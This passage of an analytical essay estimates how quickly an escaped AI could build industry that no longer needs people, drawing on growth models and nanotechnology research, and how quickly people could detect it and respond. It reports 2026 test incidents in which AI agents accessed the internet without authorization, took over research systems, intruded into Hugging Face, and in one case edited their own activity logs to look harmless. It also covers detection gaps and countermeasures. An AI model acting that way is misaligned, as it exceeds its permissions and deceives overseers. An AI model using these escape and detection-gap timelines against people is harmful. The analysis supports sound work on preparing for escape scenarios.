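By the same arithmetic, each tenfold cut in the seed adds a little over three years. American output is roughly $30 trillion a year, so 0.1% is about $30 billion. An AI with a secret income of $300 million a year would need about 19 years to build an industry as large as the American economy, or about 12 to build one a hundredth of that size. Having little money would slow the AI much less than one might think, if it could buy the right equipment and keep doing so unnoticed. Lee's permits, inspectors and curious workers would make that hard.

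An open fight would slow the industry's growth further. If people keep destroying the AI's machines, the losses add to *d*, the share that wears out each year. With Binder's delays included, the industry grows at a rate of 0.59 per year. To stop that growth, people would have to destroy machines fast enough to eliminate about 45% of them in a year if the AI built no new ones. A single strike that destroyed 90% of the industry would set it back 3.3 doublings, or almost four years.

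People wouldn't have to hit 45% of everything, though. Each sector in the model needs what the others make, so losing the power plants or the only factory for an essential part would stop the rest once their stocks ran out. A small industry would be especially vulnerable because it might have only one power plant and one factory for each essential part.

If everyone had died, nobody would attack the AI or consume its output. The AI could also take apart the buildings and vehicles that Binder's planner has to leave for people. It wouldn't have to double the electricity supply, since a large data center needs only a tiny fraction of what American power plants produce. But it would have only the robots that existed when people died, and no one to do the jobs those robots couldn't.

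This last problem is easy to miss in forecasts of growth. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, so a few such tasks wouldn't prevent an industrial explosion. But the AI would still depend on people. Even an economy that doubled every year could stop within weeks if its last human workers walked out.

### A smaller industry built to survive

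An AI that wanted only to survive could leave out most of what a modern economy makes, such as pianos or a thousand models of car. Its industry still wouldn't double much faster than Binder's fastest-growing economy, which has already dropped nearly everything that doesn't help make more equipment. A smaller industry would save time mainly by needing fewer doublings. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that the AI would have to build something as large as the whole world economy. That would take 6.6 more doublings than building a hundredth as much, or almost eight more years at 14 months per doubling.

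Binder's method doesn't show how small a complete industry could be. He says his growth rate applies equally to an economy built from scratch, but his equations allow an industry to be any size, including a thousandth of a chip factory. Real equipment has a minimum size, so a small industry, like the chip factory that makes four wafers a day, would leave most of its machines idle most of the time. The smallest complete industry might therefore double more slowly than a large one.

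Smaller machines might be able to copy themselves faster. Carl Feynman's *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024) describes a metal box about a meter on each side, containing a small robot and a complete set of miniature machine tools. An AI in a distant data center would control it. Feynman estimates that a machinist would need about a year to make all the tools in an ordinary machine shop. Tools a fifth of the size would take a fifth of the time. The robot would work four times as many hours as a person but at half the speed, so the box could copy itself in about five weeks.

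At that rate one box would become about a thousand in a year. But each copy needs about 60 kilograms of supplies. Most of that is steel, which Feynman thinks the boxes could eventually make for themselves, but about a kilogram is electronics, lubricants and other things they couldn't make. He accepts that the smallest system able to copy itself with no outside help is the entire economy. One reader disagreed, since an economy could copy itself without making pianos. Another replied that most of the difficulty is in making the last kilogram, not the steel.

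A stockpile could get around this for a while. Supplies for a million boxes would include only about 1,000 tonnes of the parts they couldn't make, which an AI might buy in advance or collect from abandoned warehouses. A million boxes would also use three gigawatts of electricity, as much as three very large data centers. Nobody has built one of these boxes, and a machine that makes small metal parts is far from an industry that can replace its own chips. Feynman's design suggests that some of an AI's equipment could multiply in weeks, but once the stockpile ran out, the equipment as a whole could multiply only as fast as the essential part that multiplied most slowly.

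The first industry able to run without people might not grow quickly. In a 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes adequacy, when machines can just barely produce something by themselves, from supremacy, when people only get in the way. In the one-machine example, where a tenth of the machines wear out each year, the number of machines would double in nine months if each could build one more a year and the AI reinvested everything. If they built only a fifth as many without people, doubling would take almost seven years. If they built a tenth as many, they could only replace the machines that wore out.

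Binder's yearly doubling requires robots that do every job at least as well as people, which is closer to supremacy than to adequacy. An AI that killed everyone as soon as its machines were adequate would therefore have a far slower-growing industry, if it survived at all. Cotra expects that by the time AIs reach supremacy in producing chips, power and everything else they run on, every country will rely on a fully automated military, and that AIs that wanted to take over could easily do so.

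## Whether biotechnology or nanotechnology could replace robots and chip factories

Binder's fastest estimate for ordinary industry, one doubling every four to eight months, still assumes mines, steel mills and factories. Tiny machines that copied themselves from common materials could multiply without any of these. If they doubled once a day, their number would grow a hundredfold in a week, while robots that doubled once a year would take more than six years to grow as much. Whether an AI could stop needing people within weeks therefore depends mostly on how soon it could develop such machines.

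The machines would also have to do useful work. They might not have to make chips at first, since existing chips could last for years, but something would have to repair the power and cooling systems. An organism that only harmed people wouldn't help the AI, because it would leave the AI without workers.

### What living things prove

In Forethought's research note on the industrial explosion, Davidson and Hadshar use living things to estimate how fast machines could ever copy themselves. Small things are quicker to build, partly because they have more surface for their weight and can take in materials faster. Some bacteria double their numbers in hours, but they may be too simple to build anything complicated. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days, and rats take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robots might eventually double in days or weeks, but not faster.

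The table uses example doubling times of two hours for bacteria and three days for fruit flies. It shows how long each would take to grow from one gram to 1,000 tonnes (30 doublings) or a billion tonnes (50 doublings) if food and space never ran out.

| Copying speed | Doubling time | One gram to 1,000 tonnes | One gram to a billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | 2 hours | 2.5 days | 4 days |
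| Fruit flies | 3 days | 3 months | 5 months |
| Rats | 6 weeks | 3.5 years | 6 years |

Machines that copied themselves only as fast as rats breed would be too slow for a takeover in weeks, unless the AI could start with a great many of them. Bacteria multiply fast enough, but nobody knows how to make anything that copies itself at that speed and can also repair a power plant.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect nanotechnology to come last, after robots have taken over physical work. In their most cautious calculation, the number of robots doubles every few days only after it has grown about a billionfold. An AI would have stopped needing people long before it had that many robots. The figures from biology matter for a newly escaped AI only if it can skip the robots. Davidson and Hadshar mention that possibility but don't estimate it.

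Epoch AI calls biological growth rates weak evidence on their own, because they prove that physical things can double very fast but not that the comparison holds for AI. They also can't be used to estimate how long it would take to invent the technology. Epoch AI gives two examples of people who correctly calculated what a future technology could do. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out in 1903 that liquid-fueled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. About 19 years early, Arthur C. Clarke described how three satellites could relay signals around the world. Their calculations, like Feynman's about storing books in a speck of dust, showed what was possible but not when it would happen.

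### Drexler's factories and Smalley's objections

Drexler's *Nanosystems* describes factories that would fit on a desk and build things from molecules, including more factories. Conveyors would carry the molecules to computer-controlled arms, which would press them together in exactly the right position, a process called mechanosynthesis. In ordinary chemistry, by contrast, molecules drift in a liquid or gas until they collide. The factories would contain no living cells or swarms of roaming robots.

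He expects them to be fast because a part a million times smaller can repeat its motion a million times as often. A factory made of such parts could therefore produce a million times as much for its weight. He calculated that each arm could carry out about a million reactions a second.

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought molecular assemblers, machines that would build things by positioning atoms and molecules, were impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents the letters in which he and Eric Drexler argued about them. Smalley had said that such a machine would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, that the fingers would be too fat to fit, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered that his designs had no such fingers. Enzymes, the proteins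 that speed up reactions in living cells, also work without them.

Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry, but pointed out that they work in water. Living things can't make steel, copper or silicon crystals, so they can't make most of what modern technology needs. If Drexler's machines worked without water, he would have to invent a new chemistry. Drexler replied that holding molecules in position would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that very few reactions would work reliably.

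Smalley's point about water is a serious problem for any plan to replace chip factories with living cells. He also predicted unwanted reactions, and researchers have begun to test that prediction.

### Eighteen carbon atoms

In 2023, the forum writer titotal, a computational physicist, reviewed two decades of work on Drexler's idea in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*. The Nanofactory Collaboration, led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, had planned four steps:

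- join a few atoms by mechanical force
- build complex structures this way under computer control
- run many such tools at once
- use them to build a factory that could copy itself.

It hoped to finish the first three by 2023 and sell nanofactories by 2030. By titotal's account, it never finished the first, though it also had far less money than it wanted. Nearly all the work was theoretical. The one experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. Only one group had ever seen the atoms on the relevant diamond surface, so the team couldn't have checked whether an experiment had worked.

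The calculations had also revealed problems. To place a pair of carbon atoms, the tool has to bond to the pair, press it against the surface until it bonds there too, then pull away. Titotal compares this to laying a brick by gluing it to both your hand and the wall, then tearing your hand off. The pair may come away with the tool. This happened four times out of five in one early simulation, although in a later, more detailed one the tool worked every time. Two tools that touched could also stick together permanently. Titotal guessed that at the current pace molecular nanotechnology would take at least 60 years, if it ever came.

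Less than three years later, a Canadian company placed the carbon, working on silicon instead of diamond, at four degrees above absolute zero. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes the work, and its 47 authors include Freitas and Merkle. The team stood specially made molecules upright on one surface and lowered a second surface onto them, a twentieth of a nanometer at a time, until a molecule released its pair of carbon atoms. This worked in 184 of 197 attempts. The team then placed pairs side by side, added more pairs on top, and made an X-shaped pattern of 18 carbon atoms.

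Across four kinds of step, 327 of 351 attempts produced the intended result. Smalley was therefore wrong about these reactions, since pushing the molecules together nearly always produced the right one. He may still be right that the list of reactions that work this way is short. The company has reported success only in adding pairs of carbon atoms and removing hydrogen, carbon and silicon. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), a companion paper, describes such methods as a prerequisite for eventual products.

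A self-copying machine is still very far away. Suppose that one contained a billion atoms and a tool placed them two at a time. If each placement took an hour (an invented figure), the job would take about 57,000 years. At Drexler's million placements a second it would take eight minutes. Errors are a problem too. If each step works 93% of the time, the chance that *n* steps all work is

0.93ⁿ

which is about 50% for ten steps and less than 0.1% for a hundred. For an even chance of making all 500 million placements without a mistake, the tool could fail only about once in 700 million tries. It now fails about once in 15. Drexler's designs allow for some broken parts, and a machine could check its work and correct some mistakes, so it wouldn't have to be that reliable. But it would have to be much faster and more reliable than anything the company has demonstrated.

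The company's history gives some idea of how long the first step took. One of its scientists joined its predecessor in 2008, and the company went from theory to experimental results in 2026, according to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, a post on his website. A superintelligence might have needed far less than 18 years. How much less depends on how many of those years went into thinking rather than making molecules, building microscopes and waiting for results, and there is no public breakdown.

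In one of his letters, Drexler reminded Smalley of Smalley's own rule of thumb, which has so far fit both men well: scientists who say something is possible are probably underestimating how long it will take, and those who say it is impossible are probably wrong.

### Starting with proteins

The best reply to these difficulties is that an AI could start with proteins instead of a microscope. Drexler proposed starting this way in 1981 because cells already use proteins as molecular machines. Engineers would design proteins that assembled themselves into simple tools in water. Those tools would help build a second generation from tougher materials, with more control over where each molecule went, and later generations would eventually work without water. Huge numbers of identical proteins can form at once, so this route avoids the need to place atoms one pair at a time.

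For decades, hardly anyone could design a protein to order, but AI programs can now propose new proteins with a chosen shape. Drexler argues in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that this has reopened the route from proteins to advanced nanotechnology. But another version of the essay, *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnologies*, says that several generations of materials and devices must still follow the proteins. Drexler expects design to be the bottleneck and the speed of progress to depend on AI.

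Titotal doubts that proteins would solve the chemical problems. A protein robot wouldn't stop two carbon tools from sticking together, and it might hold a tool less steadily than a computer-controlled microscope does. One reader of the post pointed out that Drexler once imagined enzymes making airplane parts, whereas people use them in detergents and to make food and drugs. Another suggested combining the two approaches by engineering cells to use materials such as carbon nanotubes, which only factories can make today. That would get around part of Smalley's objection, but the cells would depend on those factories until they could make the materials themselves.

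The protein route therefore makes the first generation much more plausible, but it doesn't show how quickly later generations would follow. Each generation has to work well enough to build the next, and the move out of water is the hardest step to predict because there is no natural example to copy.

### How many rounds of experiments

Faster thinking would speed up design, but the AI would still have to wait for the results of one round of experiments when the next depends on them, as it would in a chip factory. The table gives the time for the experiments alone.

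| Successive rounds | One day each | One week each | One month each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 weeks | 5 months | 20 months |
| 100 | 3 months | 2 years | 8 years |
| 500 | 16 months | 10 years | 42 years |

The numbers of rounds are only illustrations. An AI could finish the work in weeks only if it needed very few rounds and each one was very short.

Titotal expects experiments to be slow because people have to order parts, prepare samples, maintain equipment and work out why the last experiment failed, which may be because a colleague contaminated the samples. An automated laboratory could work day and night and test many ideas at once. But somebody would have to build it first, and the AI couldn't use nanotechnology to do that. An AI that escaped after companies had already built such laboratories would have a large head start, just as it would if they had already built millions of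 robots.

Even design takes time. Exact calculations of how atoms behave are too difficult, so researchers use approximations, and a good simulation can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. Titotal's readers replied that an AI could easily wait that long, and that unlimited expert labor might produce much better approximations. They also complained that the 60-year guess assumes today's pace of research, and that titotal's closer look at AI covers only about a decade without rapid self-improvement, which leaves out the superintelligence Yudkowsky has in mind. The complaint is fair, so 60 years is a poor estimate of how long a superintelligence would need. But a superintelligence would still have to solve the laboratory problems.

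The Canadian experiments show what simulation can and can't predict. As the tool pulls away, either of two bonds might break, and the carbon stays behind only if the right one does. In a simple calculation, that bond was very slightly stronger than the other, but in the laboratory it nearly always broke first. More detailed simulations did predict the transfer, so a better theorist might have expected it. But the researchers also kept getting one unintended structure. They have two explanations for it and will need further work to choose between them. Another 11 attempts went wrong in ways they couldn't explain.

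An AI might find such explanations sooner and need fewer repetitions. Cowie and colleagues repeated each step tens to more than a hundred times, although many of those attempts measured reliability and weren't separate rounds as defined in the table. If reliable simulations could replace nine rounds in ten, a 100-round project would shrink to 10 rounds and might take weeks. No one has shown that simulations of complete molecular machines could be that reliable.

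One of titotal's readers argued that anyone who finds one proposed route infeasible should become at least slightly less confident in the whole prediction. Others answered that the route was only an example, but the short doubling times came from that example.

### Working out the time for one technology

Cotra has argued that a large population of superhuman AIs would probably develop molecular nanotechnology, or something equally dramatic, within a year or two. Epoch AI complained in July 2026 that almost nobody estimates how long such technologies would take to develop, and used her claim to illustrate the point.

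Epoch AI's proposed method fixes the technology and the AIs' abilities in advance, so nobody has to imagine a superintelligence. If a billion AIs, each as good as the best human experts, could develop nanotechnology in three years, a billion smarter ones should take no longer. If the expert-level AIs couldn't do it, the analysis would at least show which step stopped them, and people could then debate whether greater intelligence would help with that step. Epoch AI admits that its examples of successful foresight are selected and that the failures might look much worse.

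It knows of only one public example of such work, Binder's design for a solar power system in *The AI industrial explosion part 4*. Binder asks how quickly solar panels could produce the energy needed to make more of them. If a system takes an amount of energy *B* to build and delivers *P* a day, it pays back that energy in

*B* ÷ *P* days

Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to last for decades. In an economy that doubled every few weeks, a panel that lasted one year would be good enough. Binder's panel is a plastic film about as heavy as thick paper, which robots would unroll and staple to the ground. Iron batteries would store power for the night. With power lines 1,000 kilometers long, the whole system would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days.

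If building the factories took no energy, such a system could double in about a week. Counting that energy raises the doubling time to 13 days, and adding processing and construction delays raises it to 16. Across four versions of the design, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month even if materials spend up to 12 days in transit at each link of the supply chain.

These are limits set by energy, not forecasts. Binder assumes plenty of robot labor and decades of engineering progress. The panels use a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and a catalyst in the batteries would have to last a year, but researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. Because he assumes this progress, his estimate covers how fast the system could multiply but not how long an AI would need to develop it.

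Cheap power also wouldn't speed up the rest of the economy much. In Binder's model of an economy that uses current technology, making energy free raises the maximum growth rate from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, which shortens the doubling time from about seven months to five and a half. Machine tools and steel then limit growth. He thinks better methods could speed up mining and smelting too, but that robot and chip production might be harder to speed up because of their long supply chains.

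Binder leaves molecular nanotechnology out of the design, but he thinks an economy based on it would still take weeks to double if it had to store energy overnight and carry it over long distances. If it did all its work where the sunlight fell, he can't rule out doubling times of several days. Something that only had to copy itself, as algae do, might be faster. At one doubling every four days, growing from a gram to 1,000 tonnes would take four months, plus the time the AI needed to invent the technology.

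## How long people take to detect an escaped AI and respond

Four months or ten years might be enough time to stop an escaped AI, but within that time people have to notice that something is wrong (detection), find out which system is responsible and who runs it (attribution), agree on what to do (decision) and do it (execution).

Some of these steps can overlap, because people can disconnect a server before they know who broke into it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had acted against real organizations during cybersecurity tests. Their reports show how long some of the steps took.

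### Three sets of test incidents

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | On the internet from July 8, inside Hugging Face July 11–13 | Three incidents, the earliest in April | July 25–28 |
| Discovery | July 19 | July 23–24 | July 28 |
| Containment | First measures July 20, last known version shut down July 29 | Tests stopped July 23 | About an hour after the alert |
| Public disclosure | July 21 | July 30 | By August 4 |

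OpenAI's agents had been on the internet for eleven days when a security alert led staff to them. But people at the company had seen signs of trouble much earlier. OpenAI's technical report dates an earlier case of unauthorized internet access to May 26, and an internal team noticed it around that time. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to a test, but the staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On July 5, after the agents caused an outage, responders found that the agents had taken over part of the research system. The company took that part offline, made repairs and resumed the tests on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

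According to OpenAI's summary, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know the significance of what the other team had seen in May. Counting from May 26, the company took 55 days to begin containing the agents, even though someone had noticed them almost at once. It lost most of that time because the people who saw the signs didn't understand them or didn't reach anyone who could act on them, so better sensors would have saved little of it.

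Containment took OpenAI ten days after the alert, even though it owned and controlled the computers involved. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving this family of models, but they later found another version and shut it down on July 29. An AI with copies on rented servers in several countries would be much harder to remove.

Anthropic found its three incidents only because it went looking after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of existing records from 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review and stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, had found all three incidents by July 24, and told the affected organizations on July 27. The earliest incidents had gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks, and the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't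 detected them either.

AISI was the fastest. AISI's *Incident Report* says that its security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of July 28, three days after the activity began. Within about an hour, staff had stopped every test run and isolated the machines. The alert came from general monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching the tests as they ran. One of OpenAI's models was responsible for two of the 19 actions that AISI identified, but AISI didn't tell the company until August 3, six days after its team noticed the transfers, according to OpenAI (2026).

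These systems were trying to complete the tests, and none seems to have been trying to survive. Some of Anthropic's models believed that the real companies they attacked were part of the exercise. Anthropic found no case in which a model copied itself elsewhere or tried to escape. AISI had given its agents internet access, so they hadn't broken out of anything. All the agents ran on computers that someone could switch off, and stopping the tests was enough to stop them.

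An AI that wanted to survive would try harder to hide than OpenAI's or AISI's agents did. OpenAI's agents left notes for one another in a system that staff could read. One of AISI's agents edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but only after someone had publicly challenged it. A hostile AI would probably also copy itself elsewhere before anyone noticed it, so an hour wouldn't be enough to contain it.

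However, the organizations had turned off some of their usual safeguards for the tests. OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have detected the attack on Hugging Face, and all three organizations have promised closer monitoring. So the incidents don't show how quickly a company would notice an escape from a closely monitored system, though they suggest that an AI could go unnoticed for weeks or months even without trying very hard to hide.

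### Working out who is responsible

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) said that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole intrusion, and that the company didn't know which model had powered it. Hugging Face later established that the agent had spent about two and a half days inside its systems, much of it over a weekend. According to OpenAI, the agents took less than 13 hours to get from a single machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

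Hugging Face used its own AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, a job that it said would usually take days. It had first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company then switched to a model it could run on its own computers. An organization without such a model ready might have lost days.

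OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer worried about its own data. It made the connection on July 20, after its own alert had led it to stolen Hugging Face passwords and keys, some of which Hugging Face had already found an attacker had taken. Attribution therefore took four days from the public disclosure, with both companies investigating and willing to share what they knew. If the AI had been running on hacked servers, no developer would have been examining them for its own reasons.

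Governments may have to act before they know who is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, Robot Insurgency, that put people in this position. RAND ran it four times in 2025 with a total of 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials. The participants played the president's senior national security advisers in a two-hour meeting.

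The exercise began after a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were under way around the world, and nobody knew who was behind them. The scenario then moved ahead one week, and the participants learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories.

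In the first meeting, participants' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move quickly to deter it from acting elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI was responsible, they thought they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks. Smith and colleagues point out that the United States could hardly mobilize against China and work closely with it at the same time.

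Uncertainty about the attacker can therefore delay a decision or lead to a wrong guess. A government that guessed wrong in the first week might spend the second trying to calm the country whose help it needed. The participants found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers the attacker might have entered, strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and preparing to disable dangerous robots. They also wanted a private channel to China, set up by both governments before any crisis.

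Participants were much less sure that anyone could carry out their decisions. In all four runs, they wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but they didn't know which ones those were or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. That would need help from the companies that make and operate the machines, many of them foreign. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once AI agents had spread as far as they had in the second meeting.

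The exercise is good evidence of how officials might disagree, but not of how long they would take, because RAND's designers chose the one-week gap and told participants the answer when it ended. Participants did not have to investigate the attack, persuade a president or switch anything off. A real government might need less than a week if a company came forward, as OpenAI did, or much longer if nobody did.

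### One day in Washington, months in Brussels

Governments took from less than a day to several months to act on AI companies in 2026. On Friday, June 12, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Anthropic disabled both late that day, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company cut off every customer to be sure of complying.

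The government's order to Anthropic came three days after Fable 5's public launch, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). The case shows that a government can get a model withdrawn within a day once it has decided to. But the dispute was about who could use the models, and neither had escaped. Officials had only one company to deal with, they knew where to send the letter, and the company obeyed. None of this would be true of an AI running on servers that nobody had identified. The government also ended the order fairly soon, on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

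The European Commission has moved much more slowly on the summer's test incidents. Its AI Office has been able to enforce the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI since August. By mid-October, the office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission might open formal investigations that month. The decision could slip into January, according to Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

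That was four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure and about eight months after the earliest of Anthropic's incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that an investigation would only be the first step toward a possible fine, and that lawyers dispute whether the rules cover these tests.

This comparison is a little unfair to the Commission, which was preparing a legal case about incidents that were already over. It would presumably move faster if an AI were still attacking people. But an escaped AI that did nothing alarming might never look like an emergency, and officials would then respond at the Commission's pace rather than the Commerce Department's.

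### Three extreme measures

Switching off one company's servers wouldn't stop an AI that had spread around the world. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone. He describes what would slow each one down, but doesn't estimate how long any of them would take from start to finish.

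The first is to set off nuclear warheads high above the Earth. Each would create an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power lines. The pulse is extremely fast, but it is close to full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 warheads, and a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The military would have to space out the detonations because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one, and nobody knows how long that takes.

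Even then, the AI's computers might survive. A building with metal siding and no windows weakens the pulse tenfold, and large data centers may be well shielded. The power grid would be more vulnerable, so people could lose the electricity they needed to keep fighting. Other nuclear powers might also think they were under attack and fire back. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be workable.

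The second measure is to shut down the internet, which Vermeer thinks someone could attempt in three ways:

- Turn off the internet's central directory, which converts names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run it, nine of them based in the United States. Many networks keep their own copies of the entries, so most lookups would start to fail only after about a day.
- Have the largest network companies stop directing traffic. This could work quickly, but the government would first need control of nearly all of these companies at once, and many are foreign.
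- Disconnect the physical cables. There are more than 1,500 exchange points where networks meet. Closing the 10 to 20 largest, along with important groups of undersea cables, would probably disrupt most traffic. Cutting everything off would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and Vermeer considers it impossible in any useful time.

A capable AI might get around all three. It could store numerical addresses in advance, or find routes through private cables and satellites. A shutdown would only stop the AI from spreading and coordinating. People would still have to remove it from each computer, and organize that without the internet. Meanwhile, the shutdown would seriously disrupt banks, hospitals, emergency services and much of industry.

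The third measure is to use other AI programs against the escaped AI. Some might copy themselves onto the computers it is running on and use up the processing power. Others would find the escaped AI and delete it. Such programs could act as fast as the escaped AI and would do less damage to infrastructure than the other two measures. They could also run in large data centers, while the escaped AI would have to run on hacked machines.

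Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work, but nobody has built programs for this purpose, so it would be quick only if someone developed them beforehand. He also warns that a program independent enough to beat the AI might be too independent for people to control.

His pessimism applies best to an AI that no longer needs people, because he assumes that it can function without human maintainers. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data center, because they don't have global reach. He also says that other responses would probably be better than a pulse when people can identify specific targets. People would have better options than these three against an AI that had escaped last week and still needed them.

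### What fits into two weeks, a year or ten years

The table compares how long some responses take with three possible windows for stopping an escaped AI. It assumes that people detect the AI early and that those who need to act are still willing and able to.

| Response | Time needed | Two weeks | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop an AI test at one organization | About an hour to a day after the alert | Yes | Yes | Yes |
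| Order a cooperative company to withdraw a model | Less than a day after the order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cut off power to known data centers | Up to about three days, less if crews stop the generators | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the AI needs them |
| Find every version inside one company | Ten days at OpenAI | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| Disconnect the main internet hubs in several countries | Unknown | Only with a plan made in advance | Probably | Yes |
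| Open a formal investigation | More than four months in the EU | No | Yes, but it might not finish | Yes |
| Stop the supply of new chips | 7 to 20 years for half the existing chips to fail | No | Slows growth only | Could weaken the AI |

If people had two weeks to stop an escaped AI, the outcome would probably depend on how fast they detected it. If they detected it as quickly as AISI did, they would have eleven days left to respond. If they took as long as OpenAI, counting from July 8, they would have three days left. That would be enough time to cut the power to a few known sites, but probably not to track down copies in other countries. If they took as long as Anthropic, the two weeks would have run out long before anyone looked. Even if people noticed the attack immediately, they would lose half the window if they spent a week unsure who the attacker was, as in the RAND exercise.

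A year would leave room for delays as long as any in the summer's incidents. If people took four months to notice the AI, they would have eight left to trace its copies, agree on a plan with other governments and disconnect the sites it used. They wouldn't have time to handle it as an ordinary regulatory case. About eight months would have passed since Anthropic's earliest incidents by the time the Commission decided whether to open an investigation.

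Ten years would be enough to pass new laws, negotiate treaties and build backup systems that let hospitals and banks run without the AI, but only if people knew about the AI from the start. If it hid for nine and a half years, they would have six months left to respond.

People may be slow to notice an AI whose industry is growing, because most of the growth comes at the end. Suppose an AI becomes unstoppable once its industry has grown about a thousandfold, which takes ten doublings. If people first notice it at a share *p* of its final size, and the industry doubles every *T*, the time they have left is

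*T* × log₂(1/*p*)

| Window | Doubling time | Time left if people notice at a tenth of the final size | At half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.4 days | 4.6 days | 1.4 days |
| One year | 5 weeks | 4 months | 5 weeks |
| Ten years | 1 year | 3.3 years | 1 year |

If people can see the industry only when it is half finished, nine years of a ten-year window would therefore pass before anyone reacted. The last year might still be enough for a government that already had a plan. But by then the AI would be about 500 times as large as when it started. It would have more sites for people to find and more ways to defend them, so carrying out the plan would take longer.

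Some responses would also stop working while people could still stop the AI in other ways. A blackout would mostly hurt people once the AI could supply its own power, and closing the chip factories would achieve little once it could make chips in factories that people didn't control.

People would do better to cut the power early, even though they would know less about the AI and find it harder to justify doing so. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff could have stopped a single test with very little disruption. By late July, the company had stopped all work on the model and was rebuilding part of its research system.
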